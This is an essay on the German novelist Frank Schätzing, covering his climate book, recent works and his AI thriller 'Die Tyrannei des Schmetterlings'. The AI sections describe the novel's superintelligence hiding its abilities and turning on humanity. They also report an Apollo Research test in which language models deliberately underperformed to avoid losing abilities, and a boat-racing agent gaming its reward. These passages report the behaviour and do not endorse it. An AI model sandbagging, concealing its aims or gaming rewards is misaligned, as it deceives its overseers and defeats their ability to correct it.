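In *Der Schwarm*, Schätzing taught science through characters who ask the obvious question. In *What If We Just Save the World?*, published by Kiepenheuer & Witsch, he gives the reader that part. He also drops the invented enemy, which in *Der Schwarm* was the yrr, and so leaves readers without somebody to blame. *What If We Just Save the World?* describes climate change as something that people can no more reason with than a virus. Season One uses his talents well, because the few lines with the delegate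 make the weakness of the Paris Agreement clearer than many newspaper articles have.

The physicist's one real mistake is to say that the West Antarctic Ice Sheet consists essentially of shelf ice. He is about right that the sea would rise by some three and a half metres if the ice sheet melted. But shelf ice already floats, so it hardly raises the sea when it melts. The rise would come from the much larger mass of ice behind the shelves, which rests on rock and which the shelves help to hold back.

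Schätzing's temperature figure is also out of date. He put warming at 1.2 degrees in January 2021, and 2024 became the first calendar year above 1.5 degrees, although the Paris limit refers to an average over a longer period.

He wants countries to follow the Paris targets by cutting their greenhouse gas emissions to zero by 2050, preferably sooner, and removing as much carbon dioxide as possible from the air. He considers this ambitious but technically achievable. One part of the book covers what individuals can do and how they can influence decision-makers, and another covers economic growth, which he calls a sacred cow. The final part describes a future in which people have done most things right. The opening part lists AI alongside killer viruses and terrorism as one of the threats that wear people down, though he jokes that the postman, not the Terminator, still brings his letters.

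Schätzing puts knowledge before any of these measures because he thinks that people who understand a threat stop feeling helpless and become harder for populists to frighten. Knowledge may reduce fear, but a lack of it is a less convincing explanation for why so little happens. By his own count, German media published 438,000 articles on climate protection in 2019, so readers had plenty of information, and the delegate in Paris also understands the problem perfectly well.

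Kiepenheuer & Witsch, the book's publisher, describes it as evidence-based and funny, and released a paperback in October 2022. It lists four foreign publishers for the climate book and 15 for *Limit*. German climate politics may interest foreign readers less than a novel featuring a hotel on the Moon.

### *Helden*, *Spaceboy* and a golden plumb line

Schätzing's next novel, *Helden* (2024), returns to the Middle Ages and to Jacop the Fox, the thief who saw a murder at Cologne Cathedral in *Tod und Teufel*, published 29 years earlier. It was not obviously the thriller he had promised. It went straight onto the bestseller lists. visitBerlin's *Frank Schätzing live 2025*, which advertises another stage show, says that the story follows on directly from the first book, in a time of enormous upheaval, and calls its world more exciting and less dark than people might expect. Schätzing was to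 bring the characters to life in the show, but the promoter postponed the tour planned for March 2025, according to a notice from the Alte Oper, a concert hall in Frankfurt.

Schätzing's most recent book, *Spaceboy* (November 2025), is part portrait of David Bowie and part memoir. Kiepenheuer & Witsch's *Spaceboy. On David Bowie. On Me* traces his enthusiasm for Bowie to 1969, when a new music teacher at his school in Cologne played the class "Space Oddity", a song about an astronaut who loses contact with the Earth. Schätzing was 12 and knew *The Lord of the Rings* by heart but nothing about pop. Before *Spaceboy*, he had used two lines from the song as the motto of *Limit*, which opens with a man waking up in space. The publisher credits Bowie, who kept reinventing himself, with inspiring Schätzing's work as an illustrator, musician and performer as well as a writer.

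In 2026 the VDV, the professional association of German surveying engineers, gave Schätzing its Goldenes Lot, or golden plumb line. According to VDV's *Theologin Margot Käßmann mit dem GOLDENEN LOT ausgezeichnet* (2023), the prize goes once a year to people who contribute to public debate on matters involving technology. The association has awarded it since 1990, and earlier winners include the former German president Joachim Gauck, the science journalist Ranga Yogeshwar and the climate researcher Mojib Latif.

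## How did he come to write about AI, and what does he think of it?

*Die Tyrannei des Schmetterlings* came out on 24 April 2018 and went to number one on the *Spiegel* bestseller list. It is a 736-page science thriller about a computer that surpasses the people who built it at a Silicon Valley company. Schätzing had already imagined a non-human mind in *Der Schwarm*, but that one, the yrr, was a product of evolution.

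Schätzing has said more about how he researches his books than about why he chose AI for this one. His subjects do not always come from long planning. Sandner (2024), in *Frank Schätzing presents "Heroes" at the Frankfurt Book Fair 2024*, reports that the idea for *Helden* came to him in the shower, although he had never intended to write a sequel. He then spent six months solely on research and kept researching while he wrote, working at his desk from ten in the morning until eight at night.

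The idea of writing about AI may have come to him just as suddenly, but the subject was hard to avoid at the time. In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, arguing that superintelligent machines could replace humans as the dominant form of life on Earth. In March 2016 a program from Google's DeepMind beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, years earlier than most experts had expected.

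Schätzing told the EU-China International Literary Festival that he reads everything he can find, including scientific publications, and interviews experts as often as he can because he considers them the best source. The AI novel includes a bibliography, and according to DW's *Frank Schätzing creates an AI dystopia in latest thriller* (2018), the works in it all portray AI gone wrong. If so, he either read mostly one side of the debate or chose to recommend only that side. Still, he was more open about his sources than he had been with *Der Schwarm*, when he agreed to acknowledge Thomas Orthmann only after a criminal complaint.

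### What a superintelligence is

A superintelligence is a machine that surpasses humans in practically every intellectual task. The researcher interviewed in acTVism's *Forscher warnt „Uebermenschliche KI wuerde uns alle toeten* (2025) defines it almost identically, as AI better than people at everything the mind can do. The researcher contrasts this with the language models that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in summer 2025, an impressive result but still within the human range.

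The word "every" matters because a chess computer can beat all the grandmasters and still do nothing except play chess. A superintelligence could also design computers, so it could build a better version of itself, which could then build a better one again. The British mathematician I. J. Good described this process in 1965 and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people "need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

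The blurb for *Die Tyrannei des Schmetterlings* begins with a sentence similar to Good's. In Galaxus' English version, the machine is the last invention that humanity "will ever make". Replacing Good's "need" with "will" turns a promise of convenience into a threat. The sentence also omits his condition about control, and the novel is about whether anyone can meet that condition.

### From a ravine to a parallel world

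The hero of *Die Tyrannei des Schmetterlings*, Luther Opoku, is the sheriff of Sierra, a quiet county in the Californian mountains known for its gold mines. He mostly deals with petty crime and illegal drugs, and he never has enough staff. One morning he has to investigate the death of a biologist who has fallen into a ravine. The trail leads to a remote research station high in the mountains. It belongs to Nordvisk Inc., one of the companies competing to build a computer that will solve humanity's great problems.

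Most of this summary of the novel comes from *The Tyranny of the Butterfly*, a review by the physicist and science writer Jaeger. The programmer Elmar Nordvisk and his company already lead the world in speech and face recognition, medical diagnosis and self-driving cars. Nordvisk then builds a quantum computer before Google, Microsoft or IBM. His AI develops into a superintelligence and takes over technological progress. Nobody can follow its results any longer, and it hides its abilities from its makers for strategic reasons.

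The machine's advances also make it possible to build "gates" to countless parallel universes, where history has gone slightly differently and the characters have doubles. Luther walks through one without noticing, meets people who ought to be dead, and begins to doubt his sanity.

Arms dealers also use the gates. They breed AI-guided dragonflies that are part animal and part machine, and villains use the products of this research in the civil war in South Sudan. In one of the novel's scenarios, AI, quantum technology and genetic engineering together lead to human extinction. In a book tip on BRF, Belgium's German-language broadcaster, the presenter adds that the supercomputer eventually sees humanity as a *Störfaktor*, a nuisance.

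Schätzing combines two independent dangers, that people may misuse what a superintelligence produces and that the superintelligence may turn against them. The physicist Max Tegmark had named both in a book published a few months earlier. According to a summary by the bookseller Lehmanns, the "enslaved god" is a superintelligence that humans control and use to make advanced technology, while "conquerors" are machines that seize power and get rid of humanity by methods people do not understand. The people at Nordvisk find out too late that the superintelligence they built and thought they controlled is a conqueror.

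### What researchers discuss and what he invented

Much of the first half of this scenario comes from serious debate. Besides self-improvement, Bostrom had discussed why a machine might hide what it can do. If its aims differ from its makers', it has a reason to behave well while it is weak, because they could still change it or switch it off. This was still a thought experiment when Schätzing used it. In December 2024 the British organisation Apollo Research tested something similar by giving language models documents stating that developers would remove abilities from any model that did too well in arithmetic. Some models then gave wrong answers on purpose.

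By 2018, AI programs were already known for producing results that nobody could follow. A neural network, the kind of program behind most modern AI, learns by adjusting millions or billions of numbers instead of using rules written by engineers, and nobody can simply read from those numbers why it produced a particular result. In the second Go game between DeepMind's program and Lee Sedol, professional commentators at first thought the program's 37th move was a mistake, but it helped to win the game.

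The machine's view of humanity as a nuisance also has a basis in the AI debate. A machine can harm people without hating them. It can pursue almost any aim more easily if it has more resources and nobody can turn it off, and people use resources and can turn it off.

Even Schätzing's dragonflies have a real precedent, though he adds the superintelligence, the arms dealers and the war. DW points out that engineers around the world are experimenting with insects and tiny robots. In 2017 Draper, an American research organisation, presented a project to steer living dragonflies with a miniature solar-powered backpack. Draper planned to send pulses of light to nerve cells that biologists had genetically altered to respond to them.

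The role of the quantum computer is less convincing. In theory, quantum computers could solve certain problems, such as finding the factors of very large numbers, much faster than ordinary computers. But nobody has shown that intelligence is a problem of this kind, and the AI systems that have advanced so quickly since 2018 run on conventional chips. Jaeger was more hopeful about what quantum computers could do for AI, though he was about to publish a book on quantum technology at the time.

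### The trouble with the gates

The gates are pure invention, and Jaeger objects to them most. But they rely on a real, though controversial, interpretation of quantum theory. The theory describes a radioactive atom as both decayed and intact until somebody measures it. Erwin Schrödinger imagined a cat in a closed box whose life depends on such an atom, so the cat should also be both dead and alive until someone opens the box. In 1957 the American physicist Hugh Everett proposed that both outcomes happen, each in its own world.

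Everett's worlds develop independently after they separate. Jaeger points out that this rules out any causal connection between them, so nobody could travel from one to another or sell weapons there. Schätzing borrows Everett's worlds but ignores their independence, which would make his plot impossible. Jaeger also complains that Schätzing doesn't explain in detail how such worlds could exist.

Jaeger is right about quantum theory as physicists use it. However, Joseph Polchinski showed in 1991 that a modified version of the theory could allow signals between Everett's worlds. Experiments have found no sign that the theory needs this change, but Schätzing could still have used it to defend the gates, since a superintelligence might discover physics that people have missed.

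But the same defence would work for anything. An informed reader of *Der Schwarm* can compare the invented worms with real ones and see how far Schätzing has departed from reality, but nobody can do that with a machine cleverer than every physicist. He can therefore have a superintelligence do whatever he needs.

The gates let Schätzing send Luther through several versions of the same world and show how one technology might lead to different futures. The title probably refers to the butterfly effect, in which a tiny change at the start makes an enormous difference later.

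### A mixed reception

Jaeger praises the novel for showing how technologies converge. He argues that for 250 years people faced one great technological upheaval at a time, and that they now face several at once. In his view, AI, biotechnology and quantum technology are more powerful and more dangerous in combination, and the novel's policeman from the mountains, who can only react to events, is a good example of how most people experience these technologies. Jaeger thinks the novel's strength is the real applications of AI it includes, and that the book draws attention to a debate society has neglected.

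The reviewer is much more critical of the storytelling. He calls the story of the genius and the villains who exploit him a lacklustre "cock and bull story", and says the descriptions of scenery are hard on the nerves. His praise deserves a little caution, because he had written a book on the same technologies and recommends it in the review. His criticism is more convincing because he liked the message and still found the plot absurd.

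He also compares Schätzing with Dan Brown, whose thriller *Origin* features a computer genius who builds a quantum computer before anyone else, as Schätzing's novel does. *Origin* came out in October 2017, probably too late to have influenced Schätzing's book, which has more than 700 pages and appeared the following April.

BRF's presenter was friendlier and said that Schätzing had packed in every aspect of AI science, but the item came with a competition for two free copies. The presenter also noted that the theme was not new and named earlier authors, from Arthur C. Clarke to the German thriller writer Karl Olsberg.

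Schätzing again took care over the presentation. In its material on *The Tyranny of the Butterfly*, his publisher Kiepenheuer & Witsch mentions book trailers, films about how he made them and web design awards for his homepage. The publisher lists sales of translation rights to the Czech Republic, Hungary, Italy, Norway, Russia and Turkey. It offers English-speaking publishers only a summary and a sample, so the novel has had little chance to influence the English-language debate about AI.

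### Hope and fear in 2018

Schätzing gave an interview about AI to the weekly magazine *Stern* around the time of publication. According to DW, he pointed out that some prominent AI researchers wanted the state to supervise their field, though DW does not say that he called for this himself. He also said that AI could improve our lives enormously but could equally lead to disaster, and that there would then be no going back.

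He sounded more cheerful that October in Deutsche Telekom's *AI creates space for empathy* (2018). The interview was part of the telephone company's campaign about whether optimists or pessimists were right about AI. The company uses AI, so it had good reason to calm the public, though Schätzing had good reason to alarm it because he had a new thriller about AI. The headline also overstates what Schätzing said, which was only that people would "hopefully" find new activities that encourage their empathy.

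His greatest hope was that AI would relieve people of work and leave them more time for their humanity. He mentioned better diagnoses and therapies, a better-run financial system and machines to do the jobs people should not have to do. People could then think about how to end inequality and give the ten billion people alive in 2050 a fairly good life. His greatest fear was a machine that becomes smarter than people but does not act in their interest.

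When the interviewer asked about self-awareness, Schätzing said he was convinced that a machine would develop it at some point, and he did not think this would necessarily be bad. For the time being, he assumed that people would manage to program an AI to keep working in their interest even as it improved itself. If it became self-aware, people might still be able to communicate with it, and its aims might at least not clash with theirs. If they did clash, he said, the machines would surely have the advantage.

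Schätzing hopes AI will give people time for one another, but his argument undercuts that hope. Asked whether AI would make people lazy, he replied that today's society is both the most technologically advanced and the busiest in history. If technology has left people busier than ever, it is hard to see why AI would free up their time. But he was probably wrong about the past. German workers averaged more than 3,000 hours a year in 1870 and about 1,400 in 2018. Machines are a large part of the reason, so the history supports his hope.

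### Do the hope and the warning fit together?

They are consistent. Schätzing expects great benefits if the machine's aims are compatible with ours and disaster if they are not, so the outcome depends on whether people can program it properly. But he gives no reason to assume they can, and several of his other statements are reasons to doubt it.

In the same interview he says that people invent technology faster than society can adapt to it and are always "lagging behind". Society may therefore not get the most difficult invention right in time. If there is no going back from a disaster, as he told *Stern*, people cannot learn from a failed first attempt.

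The word "programming" also makes the task sound easier than it is. Developers usually train a modern AI system by rewarding behaviour that scores well, rather than writing an aim into it directly, and the system may learn to get the score without doing what they wanted. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game in which players earned points by hitting targets along the course. Instead of finishing the race, the program steered the boat in circles through a lagoon, hitting the same three targets repeatedly, and scored higher than human players.

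The boat had no self-awareness, and a system can pursue the wrong aim very effectively without being aware of anything. Schätzing overlooks this when he connects a machine's capacity for conflicting intentions with the moment it becomes aware of itself. His first, shorter answer, about a machine that is smarter than people and does not act in their interest, describes the danger better because it does not depend on consciousness.

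The novel also gives a reason to doubt his optimism. If a machine can hide its abilities, it can probably hide its aims too, and then its makers can't find out whether they have succeeded by talking to it. Schätzing did not mention this problem to Deutsche Telekom, although he built a plot on it.

### What he has said since

In 2019 Schätzing discussed AI with Miriam Meckel, publisher of the business magazine *WirtschaftsWoche*, at the Cologne literature festival lit.COLOGNE. LoveReading's blurb for the recording lists the questions, including what AI will mean for the labour market and whether it will complement people or eventually replace them, but doesn't give his answers.

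He has said very little on record about AI since 2022, when ChatGPT made the subject part of everyday life. That year he called climate change the greatest threat to humanity, and he then returned to the thirteenth century for *Helden*. He told Cologne Tourism that the last part of that trilogy should follow within about three years. The London Speaker Bureau still offers him as a speaker on AI, climate and energy, so he may well have said more about AI at paid private events.

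His silence is noticeable because the debate came much closer to his novel in those years. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Karl Olsberg, the thriller writer whom BRF had named as a predecessor, did discuss these warnings, under his real name, Karl von Wendt, in a 2024 interview with Heil in *Künstliche Intelligenz außer Kontrolle*.

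In 2018 Schätzing raised the issues of state supervision and machines that outgrow people, and both have since become part of AI policy. In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders proposed an international authority that could inspect and restrict work on superintelligence. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires companies that develop the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks.
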